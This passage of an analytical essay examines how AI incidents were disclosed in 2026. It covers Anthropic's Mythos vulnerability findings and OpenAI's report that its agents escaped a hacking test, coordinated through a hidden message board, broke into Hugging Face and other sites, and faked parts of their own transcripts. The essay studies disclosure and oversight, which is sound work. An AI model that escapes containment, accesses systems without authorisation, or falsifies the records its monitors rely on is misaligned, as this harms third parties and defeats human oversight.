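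A longer deadline puts less pressure on maintainers but gives other people more time to find the same flaw. Others had already found some of the flaws that Anthropic reported. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 18 that developers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws.

### Proving possession without revealing a flaw

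Carlini and colleagues admitted that withholding so much made their claims hard to verify. As a partial remedy, they published cryptographic hashes of 15 documents, each describing or demonstrating an unrepaired flaw. These hashes were commitments to documents that outsiders could not yet read, unlike FireEye's hashes.

To make a commitment, Anthropic writes the document, runs it through a standard function called SHA-3 and publishes the result, a string of 56 characters. After the maintainers repair the flaw, Anthropic publishes the document. Anyone can then run the document through the same function and check that the two strings match.

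Two properties of the function make this work. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the document, so an attacker learns nothing useful from it. Nor can anyone feasibly find a different document that produces the same string, so Anthropic can't write a better report in July and pretend it had it in April. (An attacker could test guesses about a very short, predictable document, but a detailed technical report is much too hard to guess.)

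The method offers limited proof. Carlini and colleagues point out that a committed file could be empty, and nobody would know until Anthropic revealed it. Even a valid document does not show that the model found the flaw without help, and 15 documents can't establish a claim about thousands of flaws.

Anthropic later extended the method to a public ledger, which held 7,349 hashes on 2 November. Withdrawn commitments stay on the list, so readers can see how many claims did not hold up. The dates are weaker evidence because Anthropic takes them from its own records and acknowledges that a date can be earlier than the day it calculated or first listed the hash (Anthropic, 2026). A sceptic would need an independent copy of the page to prove that a hash was public on a given day.

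Commitments also depend on the company opening them on time. About two months after the announcement, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* reported ten flaws that had passed the 90-day deadline without Anthropic publishing any details. Because the policy allows extensions, outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had breached it.

### The AI Security Institute's tests

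The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI, had also tested the model. It used "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April, reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the exercise, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. It failed to finish a second exercise, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment.

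The exercise was easier than a real attack because the model started with access to the network, no defenders tried to stop it, and it faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks, but declined to say whether it could defeat good defences. Taking over a simulated network is also a different skill from finding software flaws, so the result does not show that the model found thousands of unknown flaws in real software, which was Anthropic's largest claim.

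In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10, as Mythos Preview had in April.

Ten attempts is a small sample. A model that succeeds 45% of the time has about a one-in-four chance of finishing three or fewer out of ten, and about the same chance of finishing six or more. Some of the apparent improvement between April and May could therefore be luck, and two models that each scored three may not be equally good. The newer version's success at Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, is better evidence that it had improved.

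### The defenders' head start

These tests allow a rough estimate of how long defenders had before another company's model could do something similar. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that the institute published its May results on a Wednesday, which was 13 May.

- Anthropic announces Mythos Preview: 7 April
- The institute reports that GPT-5.5 has matched its April score: 13 May, 36 days later
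- A 90-day deadline that began on 7 April expires: 6 July, 54 days after that

A maintainer who learned of a flaw on the day of the announcement and took the full 90 days to patch it would have left the software exposed for nearly eight weeks after 13 May, when a rival caught up on this exercise. Few needed that long, and serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Even at that speed, a maintainer had to hear from Anthropic by 29 April to have a patch ready by 13 May, and users then had to install it.

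The actual lead on this exercise was shorter than 36 days, because OpenAI must have finished GPT-5.5 before the institute could test it. But many Glasswing partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before 7 April, so they had more time than everyone else.

Matching Mythos Preview's score also didn't necessarily make GPT-5.5 as useful to attackers, because OpenAI could refuse dangerous requests or restrict who used the model for hacking. GPT-5.5 may have been worse, too, at the skills that worried Anthropic most. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) cited two academic benchmarks on which Mythos Preview was still the strongest model at developing exploits in late May.

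A long lead was not a safe assumption in any case, because AI cyber capabilities were advancing quickly. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded that trend.

### Finance ministries, central banks and banks

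Anthropic had been talking to US officials about the model before announcing it. On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of several of the largest US banks. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported that they wanted the banks to know about the risk and take precautions. Later that week, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said Anthropic had agreed to hold back the model "until our officials have figured everything out". But Anthropic said it was holding the model back because it first needed safeguards to block the most dangerous outputs.

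Other countries followed quickly. The Bank of Canada met its country's main lenders on 10 April, and the Bank of England planned a similar meeting. On 12 April Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), said that the global monetary system was not ready for such threats, according to AFP's *IMF chief warns global monetary system not ready for AI cyber threats* (2026). Bloomberg's *IMF Urges Nations to Stay at Frontier of Mounting AI Risks* (2026) reported that her colleague Tobias Adrian urged governments to be "extremely proactive" at the IMF's spring meetings that week.

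How much a bank could do depended on whether it had access to the model. JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and BNY were testing it, and JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the model showed many vulnerabilities that needed fixing. But in The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026), European regulators and executives complained that they had not been kept informed. "If what they say is true then it is obviously serious," one banker said, adding that it was too early to know.

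A bank without access had only general advice to follow. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute recommended measures such as installing security updates quickly and keeping good logs, and Anthropic also suggested using models already on sale to look for flaws. The advice was sensible, but most banks had probably heard much of it before, and none of it was as specific as CISA's order to disconnect Orion.

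Bloomberg's *Mythos AI Sparks Fear and Confusion Among Global Finance Elite* (2026) described "dread" among policymakers and said they had far more questions than answers. But holding meetings and testing systems is not strictly panic. A public warning that AI could threaten the banking system might also have frightened depositors or investors. Neither The Irish Times' article nor Bloomberg's account of the Treasury meeting mentions withdrawals or falling bank shares, though both appeared within ten days of the announcement.

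The complaints about access had some effect. At first, confidentiality agreements limited what Glasswing partners could tell outsiders. An Anthropic spokeswoman quoted by Tech Brew said the partners had asked for these agreements, and the company had since adapted them so key information could reach more people. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* says financial regulators had been privately pressing for this. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations would join the original 50 or so.

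Anthropic had a reasonable case for limiting access at first, since each additional user is another way for a dangerous model to reach an attacker. Outsiders also benefited when a partner such as Microsoft or Apple fixed its products. But a bank in Frankfurt runs a lot of software that no Glasswing partner wrote. Giving the bank's supervisors early access to findings about shared software would have carried less risk than giving them the model.

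### How many flaws developers have repaired

The clearest successes came from organisations that could repair their own code. By 22 May, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them high or critical.

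Open-source projects have struggled to keep up. Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list, preserves some of the May figures from Anthropic's public dashboard:

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

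The November figures include flaws that other Claude models found. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. The number of flaws reported but not known to be patched tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,450.

The 90-day deadlines no longer explain the gap between reports and patches, though in May Anthropic could reasonably say that most of them had not yet passed. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws reported by 22 May, 967 of the reports made by that date would still have had no known patch more than five months later. Some of those reports were probably not of real flaws, and Anthropic may have missed some unannounced repairs. But the patch count can also overstate users' safety, because a patch protects only people who install it.

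Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were badly short of time, and some asked it to slow down. The company says it tries to agree on a pace with each project and to include a suggested fix where it can. It sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports without an independent check, some because maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. It warns that these may include false positives. Its $4 million in donations, if shared equally among the 680 projects that have received reports, would come to less than $6,000 each.

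The failure seems to have come after disclosure, because many of the people Anthropic told were in a position to act but lacked the time. Sending reports faster might only have lengthened the queue, but holding them back left thousands of flaws that someone else could find. In June, Garrity estimated that Anthropic, at its pace up to then, would need about 2.4 years to report everything it had found.

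### Exaggeration and self-interest

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the well-known security expert Bruce Schneier complained that developers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic expected people to take its word for the rest. He thought there was "something fishy" about the data.

Anthropic's claim of thousands of serious flaws went well beyond what people had checked in April. Outside contractors had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating in 89% of them. By 22 May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 open-source flaws that the model rated high or critical. They found that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were high or critical.

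The claim probably still holds after the correction. Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 open-source flaws high or critical, and 62.4% of those is nearly 3,900, not counting flaws the partners found. Maintainers have been more skeptical, however. Garrity found that among flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude put 91.5% in the top two categories and maintainers put 51.3% there. Maintainers often know better than outsiders whether an attacker could reach the faulty code, but they might also prefer not to call their own software dangerous.

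Results also varied between projects. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, received five findings from Mythos. Three were false positives, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability. This sample is too small to estimate the overall error rate reliably, but it shows why maintainers might resent receiving large numbers of reports.

Garrity also found that Anthropic's public figures were inconsistent. Nearly five months after the launch, the dashboard listed 421 patched flaws and the ledger only 202. He suspected that AI had helped compile the ledger and that people had not reviewed it enough. The mismatch does not show that the flaws were invented, but Anthropic needed its public records to be consistent because it was asking people to trust other records they couldn't inspect.

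The announcement was also good advertising, as critics had said of the GTG-1002 report. Anthropic planned to charge Glasswing participants for the model after the credits ran out, at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the fragments of text a model reads and writes). By May it was also selling a separate tool that scans code for flaws. The $100 million in credits was less generous than the same sum in cash, because Anthropic sets the price of its models.

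But the company also gave up sales by keeping its strongest model off the open market, and some of the evidence came from outside Anthropic. A British government body ran the network exercise, and Mozilla shipped the Firefox repairs. A sceptic could accept that outside evidence and still reject Anthropic's count of serious flaws.

### Attacks on AI-discovered flaws

The early data do not show a wave of attacks on flaws that AI had found. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found evidence that attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 published flaws discovered with AI tools, or 1.3%, compared with 1.4% of all flaws. Recorded Future (2026), a threat-intelligence company, judged that most AI-enabled attacks it saw in the first half of 2026 added AI to existing methods and did not run fully on their own.

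This is mildly reassuring about the disclosure process, because publishing AI-found flaws does not seem to have made them unusually attractive to attackers. But the figures cover many AI tools besides Claude and stop at the end of June, when most of Anthropic's findings were still secret. They also do not measure misuse of Mythos Preview.

They also do not link any attack to the April announcement, and such a link would be very hard to find. The hackers in Anthropic's September 2026 report used ordinary Claude models, which anyone could have tried without hearing of Mythos. If a criminal read in April that AI could find decades-old flaws for a few thousand dollars, and then used an ordinary model to search the same kind of software, investigators could not tell where the idea came from.

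## OpenAI and Hugging Face, July and August 2026

Anthropic's April 2026 warning was about what attackers might do with a powerful model, but in July OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company, without anyone telling them to. They had got onto the internet during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face shut them out and disclosed the break-in on 16 July, without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI learned on 20 July that the models were its own and said so publicly the next day.

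The disclosure lag was only one day, but OpenAI staff had seen warning signs three times before the break-in, and the company did not publish a full account of those signs until 26 August.

### Who knew what, and when

Most of these dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training, already leaving one another messages, reach the internet without permission | One OpenAI team, at about this time |
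| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about scanning inside OpenAI's research network | On-call staff, who advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents overload a shared service and it goes down | Security staff, who find that someone had taken administrator control of it |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which shuts them out on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach | The public, but not whose agents they were |
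| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach affected OpenAI's data | OpenAI knows of the breach but not of its own role |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests | OpenAI's security staff, who see no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | The two companies compare what they have found | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |

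The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the breach. Staff investigating it traced the scanning to ExploitGym, the hacking test, and saw that agents were using a shared service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. They still advised that the run could continue, and OpenAI's report gives no reason. The alert may have seemed routine because a hacking test produces traffic that looks like hacking.

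Eight days later, after the shared service failed, security staff took it offline, rebuilt it and removed the login details that the agents had in common. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board, although one team had seen it in May and the on-call staff had in June. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet early the next day.

Staff had detected the activity but not understood it, so nobody had a reason to consider telling anyone outside. A disclosure rule would have made no difference at that point, though requiring staff to pass such sightings to a single team might have helped.

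OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but the company had already studied this incident closely and improved its monitors' ability to detect this kind of behaviour. A fairer test would use an incident the monitors' designers had not seen.

Even after the successful alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, staff did not begin stopping the tests until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

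### How the two companies made the connection

On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials, such as access keys, among files the agents had stored on an outside account. They contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials replaced. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them after its own breach. In its investigation, it had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account.

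These details worked much like the indicators FireEye published in 2020. Each company had its own records, and the same items appeared in both. Hugging Face's public announcement helped because OpenAI learned from it that there was a breach to match. But OpenAI would probably have called about the credentials anyway, and the private exchange settled the question.

When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it asked whether it had been a victim. If Hugging Face already had the server name in its records, the companies could have discovered the agents three days sooner by comparing records that day. Hugging Face had already shut the agents out, so the delay mostly hurt OpenAI, which lost control of its cluster on 19 July.

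The damage at Hugging Face was serious but limited. Agents ran commands on 41 of its servers, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets.

OpenAI's technical report also describes an earlier misuse of Hugging Face accounts. On 26 May, agents found six leaked access keys and used them to create a repository and a small web application on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July breach. OpenAI described the episode 92 days after it happened, and the report does not give the date it told Hugging Face.

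### How OpenAI's account changed

OpenAI (2026) published its first statement on 21 July under a headline about partnering with Hugging Face to address a security incident. In the first paragraph, but not the headline, OpenAI attributed the incident to its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". OpenAI said the models had broken in to get the answers to their test, and that its security team had discovered the activity internally.

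The statement left out the sighting in May, the alert in June and the failure of the shared service in July. OpenAI had known about its role for only a day, and it called its findings preliminary. Publishing then was still the right decision, since security teams elsewhere might otherwise have spent weeks looking for a criminal gang. But OpenAI had opened a security incident about the shared service only 16 days earlier, and it could have mentioned that in a sentence.

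On 24 July Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions the day before. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. On 28 July it added seven points to its first statement, and Hugging Face published its own 23-page report at about the same time, according to Fortune.

One of the seven points corrected the term "pre-release model", because the model was an internal prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release. This was reassuring, since "pre-release" suggests a product that customers will soon use. OpenAI also disclosed that agents had used leaked credentials to enter four accounts on four other services.

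A talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August changed the story much more. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported OpenAI's account that the agents had used a secret message board throughout May and June and broke out again two days after staff had cleaned up the system. The first statement had made the breach seem sudden, but the talk made it look like the end of a two-month problem that OpenAI had already failed to fix once.

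The newspaper also wrote that staff did not notice for weeks. Three weeks after the talk, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reported that one team had noticed in late May. Both statements can be true, because the first message dates from 12 May, but they give very different impressions of what OpenAI knew in June.

OpenAI published that post and its 37-page technical report on the same day. It wrote in the report that some early signals "could have triggered" an earlier response, and in the post that they "should have". The alert of 27 June appears in one paragraph of the report, but not in its closing table of key events or in the post's timeline of 16 events. A journalist working from either list would have missed the clearest example of staff seeing the problem and letting it continue.

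The report also qualified OpenAI's July statement that no model planned for release had helped to exploit Hugging Face. That statement was still accurate, but the model that took over OpenAI's own cluster on 19 July belonged to the same family as Astra, the company's next major release. OpenAI added in August that this model had been trained differently from Astra.

The pattern of these revisions probably reduced trust in OpenAI somewhat. The company first issued its one clear correction, which made the incident sound less alarming, then added details that mostly made its own handling look worse. That order could have an innocent explanation, since checking which model was involved is much quicker than reconstructing two months of activity. But outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI was still learning what had happened or was releasing bad news slowly.

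Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's report was almost all text, whereas Hugging Face's included lines of code and evidence from its systems. Defenders therefore got more usable evidence from Hugging Face, the victim, than from OpenAI, whose models had attacked it. Forlini also noted that OpenAI had not published the prompt it gave the agents.

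### What the outside investigators could see

METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, published a separate 91-page report on 26 August, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who wrote it, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits.

The investigators started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, which recorded what individual agents did and wrote as they reasoned. OpenAI soon added about 200 more. The investigators suspected that this was not enough, so they took a random sample of messages from the agents' message board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Most of those agents were missing from the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test with more messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

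OpenAI then invited the investigators back and gave them many more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. When they sampled another 100 messages, they traced 93 to the exact actions that produced them and identified a likely author for six more. This is strong evidence that the second set was nearly complete, at least for that message board. The improvement also shows how much an outside investigation depends on what the company provides. On the last visit, the investigators learned that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. Their report would have missed this if they had published after the second visit, as they had offered to do.

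The investigators had a narrow scope. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first message boards in May and the takeover of OpenAI's own cluster on 19 July. Nearly all the transcripts came from the last week of that period. The investigators had agreed on seven questions about how the agents behaved. OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs were outside the scope.

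Although the 27 June alert fell within the period the investigation covered, the investigators had no mandate to ask why the test had continued. Hugging Face can confirm some of the July dates, but OpenAI is the only source for what its staff knew in May and June.

OpenAI could also remove any information that was not already public, except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. For instance, it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, while the private version had more than 100. In return, the investigators could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had made any important removals that were not noted in the report, and they wrote that it had not. Readers can't see what was removed, so they have to rely on the investigators' assurance that it would not change the conclusions.

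That assurance is quite valuable because it comes from people who saw the material. Their role resembles that of the intermediary Carnegie and Carson recommend for secret intelligence. But the company under investigation had the final say over publishing anything confidential, a decision that a nuclear inspectorate normally makes itself.

Wijk and colleagues disclosed other pressures. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admitted that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in, which affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions.

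Their reliance on AI was another weakness. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, do most of the analysis. They found mistakes in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them, though they saw no specific case of it lying.

METR had wanted investigators to have more access, according to The Decoder. It proposed letting them search training data for similar incidents and remove parts of that data to see whether a model's behaviour changes. Without such access, the investigators could describe what the agents did in July but not how training had led them to do it.

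### What the investigators added and disputed

The most useful additions were that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI's technical report does not give the number of agents. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) still left some readers with an inflated figure by reporting that "thousands" of agents had collaborated. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, but most never found the board.

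The investigators also looked for agents that had tried to warn a person. They found none, though between three and six had briefly considered it. OpenAI says some agents refused to take part, but their refusals did not help Hugging Face.

They also partly filled the gap that Forlini had noticed. They did not publish the prompt, but reported that the instructions clearly told agents to use only one specified weakness and warned that other methods would fail the test. Without this detail, a reader might suspect that OpenAI had told its agents to win by any means.

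Wijk and colleagues disagreed with OpenAI's first statement about the agents' motive. Agents could produce the correct answer to any of their tasks within hours of finding one another. But they expected the scoring system to check how they had got the answer, and broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how that system worked. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack would not have improved their scores.

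OpenAI's blog post of 26 August largely agrees with this, but its technical report still describes the agents as trying to steal solutions. The difference matters because a company that thinks its agents want the answers will hide the answers, but if the agents are trying to deceive whoever checks their work, the company also has to worry about its records.

The two reports are hardest to reconcile on whether the agents' manipulation affected the logs. OpenAI wrote that none of the agents' attempts to manipulate the record of their actions had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of their set, in which agents had faked a command's output. OpenAI may have meant only that no agent had altered an existing entry, and Wijk and colleagues didn't find a successful case of that either. They also described the false entries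 as small, obvious tests.

But someone who read only OpenAI's report would conclude that the logs were intact. OpenAI had seen drafts of the outside report, but Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's before publication and so could not respond to it. AI companies base almost all their disclosures on monitoring data, so any evidence that agents can falsify it deserves more than a sentence in a report.

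### Which responses followed from disclosure

Many of the urgent repairs came before OpenAI said anything in public. Hugging Face detected the breach itself and replaced credentials. OpenAI stopped the tests on 19 and 20 July because of an internal alert. On 6 July, five days before the breach, it had reported the first software flaw to JFrog, the company that makes the shared service. It reported the later flaws privately as well, and helped JFrog check the repairs.

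The first public statement did not name JFrog's product, Artifactory. OpenAI named it a week later, without saying whether a repair was available. Naming it alerted other companies that run Artifactory, but could also have shown attackers where to look.

OpenAI shut down the models from the prototype's family by 23 July and stopped all training of the prototype on 25 July. In August it announced a pause in some training of its latest models, and its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. The company attributes its stricter safeguards to the breach and, separately, to Astra's abilities. Public criticism may have made the pause easier to justify inside OpenAI, but nothing OpenAI has published shows that criticism caused it. OpenAI would have had the same safety reasons to stop training if it had kept the breach secret.

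A new rule for the most severe alerts requires staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If OpenAI had applied this rule on 27 June and classed the alert as severe, the test would probably have stopped. The rule will also interrupt a lot of harmless work if monitors raise many false alarms, which is a good reason to limit it to severe cases.

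Other responses do depend on publication. The Cloud Security Alliance published its *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) on 27 July, six days after OpenAI's statement. Hundreds of corporate security chiefs reviewed the document, which was meant for companies that run AI agents. The Alliance could hardly have written it if OpenAI and Hugging Face had dealt with the breach in private. But it had little to work from, because it published a day before OpenAI's first update and more than a week before anyone outside learned what had happened in May and June.

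The outside investigation also depended on the breach being made public, because METR could not otherwise have offered to investigate it. METR published its proposal for such investigations on 28 July and reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July. Talks had almost certainly started earlier, so publishing the proposal is unlikely to have prompted the agreement.

The similar disclosures by competing labs after the breach are harder to classify. OpenAI's statement may have led them to search their own records, since it described a kind of behaviour they might not have thought to look for. But a lab could also have found its own incident first and been waiting for a good moment to publish it. To tell which happened, we would need to know when each lab began its search.

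Some of the restrictions on independent auditing that Senator Blumenthal complained about in September were already public because Wijk and colleagues had published their terms.

### Alarm and trust

The coverage was dramatic. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that Sam Altman had called the event "a significant security incident", which was milder than the headline. But headlines reflect editors' views of a story and don't show whether readers panicked. Neither company had publicly traded shares at the time, so there was no share price to fall overnight, as FireEye's did after its announcement.

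People who knew the subject mostly responded by asking for more information. This is some evidence that a frank early statement does not cause panic, though executives and security chiefs are not typical members of the public. Axios reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation on the first day. He also said that no single company "working in secret" would solve AI safety.

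What came out later hurt OpenAI's credibility more. In September, The Next Web described how two outsiders searching the open web had found the German wiki that OpenAI's agents had taken over in May. OpenAI replied that it had already reported similar behaviour. This was true in a general sense, because both of its August publications describe agents leaving messages in places not meant for them. But neither publication mentions the wiki, so its owners could not have learned from them that their site was involved.

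## Incidents disclosed late, and the reporting rules that followed

OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face breach a day after learning of it, but said nothing about the German wiki incident until outsiders had published the story. Within two weeks of that story, OpenAI adopted rules for reporting misbehaviour by its models, including cases that no law requires it to report. Two months later, California sued the company, based partly on what OpenAI had published.

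### The German wiki

In May 2026, OpenAI's agents took over DSEwiki, a site that belonged to a community of German software developers and had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) puts the number of posts at roughly 17,000, while The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* gives 18,000. Someone later deleted the pages, but researchers led by the Nightingale Collective rebuilt them from the wiki's edit history and published their findings on 4 September.

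Reuters reported the same day that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks and kept quiet while dealing with the aftermath of the Hugging Face breach. A spokesperson said the company's legal team had not discouraged an investigation. On Saturday OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. It said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing this kind of information, and promised a framework within weeks.

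OpenAI said in its defence that the wiki was a case of misalignment, not a security incident like the Hugging Face breach. The Next Web accepts this distinction because the breach had security consequences for another company, while the wiki looked to OpenAI like a research finding.

That probably explains the silence, since security teams have a routine for notifying victims and research teams usually don't. But it is a poor justification. Whichever team handled the case, OpenAI's agents had filled someone else's wiki with thousands of posts. The direct harm was small because hardly anyone used the site. The posts mattered more as evidence that agents had been writing to outside websites two months before they broke into Hugging Face.

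### The Australian Medicare portal

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the hacking of an Australian government website among the admissions that followed the Hugging Face breach. The site was the portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, which makes the intrusion more serious than one into an abandoned wiki. The article gives no dates and no explanation from the company.

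The office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to government databases holding sensitive health information, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. The allegation may concern the same case, but his office does not name the country. No court has tested the claim.

An agent that loaded a public page on a health portal has done little harm, but one that opened patients' records may have exposed the medical information of people who have never heard of OpenAI. The portal's operator has to check its logs to find out which happened. If it deletes old logs on a schedule, each week of delay makes that harder.

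### How long each disclosure took

The Indian Express reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also disclosed similar incidents months after they happened. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July.

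According to an ITPro headline, incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic resulted from misconfigurations at one testing firm, Irregular. If that is right, a prompt report from any of the three could have led the other two to check their own tests.

The table includes the Hugging Face breach for comparison. A dash marks a date missing from the press accounts. Dates are in 2026 unless marked otherwise.

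| Incident | Occurred | Company learned | Affected party told | Public told | Revealed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July | OpenAI, for its own role |
| German wiki | May | Weeks before 4 September | – | 4 September | Outside researchers |
| Anthropic's test breaches | From April | – | – | 30 July | Anthropic |
| File uploaded so that a model could cite it | October 2025 | – | – | 16 September | OpenAI |
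| Workbook uploaded for other agents | April | – | – | 16 September | OpenAI |
| California earnings figures | – | 25 May | – | 16 September | OpenAI |
| Stray instructions in summaries | – | 9 August | – | 16 September | OpenAI |

The disclosure lag ranged from one day for Hugging Face to 114 days for the earnings figures. For the wiki it was several weeks, and at most 46 days if OpenAI's leaders first heard of the wiki after they learned of their role in the Hugging Face breach.

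The time from an incident to its publication includes any delay in detecting it. This was between 96 and 126 days for the wiki, depending on when in May the posts began, and between 91 and 120 days for the earliest of Anthropic's breaches. The file upload of October 2025 took at least 320 days to become public. A company can decide to publish sooner after it detects an incident, but it may need better monitoring to detect incidents sooner.

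The column for the date a company privately notified victims has the most gaps, though it matters most to them. Newspapers report when the public learned of an incident, but rarely ask when the company told the owner of the affected website. Companies could fill this gap by including the date of private notice in each public report, without naming the recipient.

### OpenAI's framework of 16 September

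Under OpenAI's new framework, any employee may flag a suspected case of misalignment. The safety and alignment teams review it (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*), and their senior leaders decide whether to investigate further, according to the Indian Express. An employee who thinks OpenAI should disclose an incident but is overruled can appeal to the company's senior leadership.

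Each case goes onto one of three tracks:

- **Ready for disclosure:** the case needs little more investigation, and OpenAI aims to publish within six business days.
- **Minor investigation:** the case needs more technical review, and the target is 12 business days.
- **Larger investigation:** the case is complex and usually involves third parties. Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents* notes that this track has no fixed timetable.

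OpenAI may also publish an initial notice before it has finished investigating. It says the framework favours openness even when an incident's significance is still unknown. Security concerns, legal obligations and responsible disclosure rules can delay the details.

Publishing before the cause is known is a sensible default, as FireEye's early release of its countermeasures showed. But early accounts are sometimes wrong. OpenAI, for example, had to correct its description of the "pre-release" model in July. An initial notice can reduce this risk by separating what investigators have confirmed from what they suspect.

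The third track is the weakest part of the framework. Cases that affect people outside the company are the most urgent, yet they generally go to this track, the only one without a deadline. There can be good reasons to delay publication, since the victim may be investigating or may need time to repair a flaw before attackers hear of it, but these reasons do not apply to telling the victim. The targets that Fried and Sabin describe cover only publication. A separate deadline for private notice would have helped the owner of DSEwiki more than an earlier blog post.

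Fried and Sabin describe the targets by track but do not say when each period begins. If the six days begin only when reviewers assign a case to a track, OpenAI could meet every target and still leave a case unreviewed for months. A target that ran from the first employee's flag would be harder to meet, but outsiders would learn much more from it.

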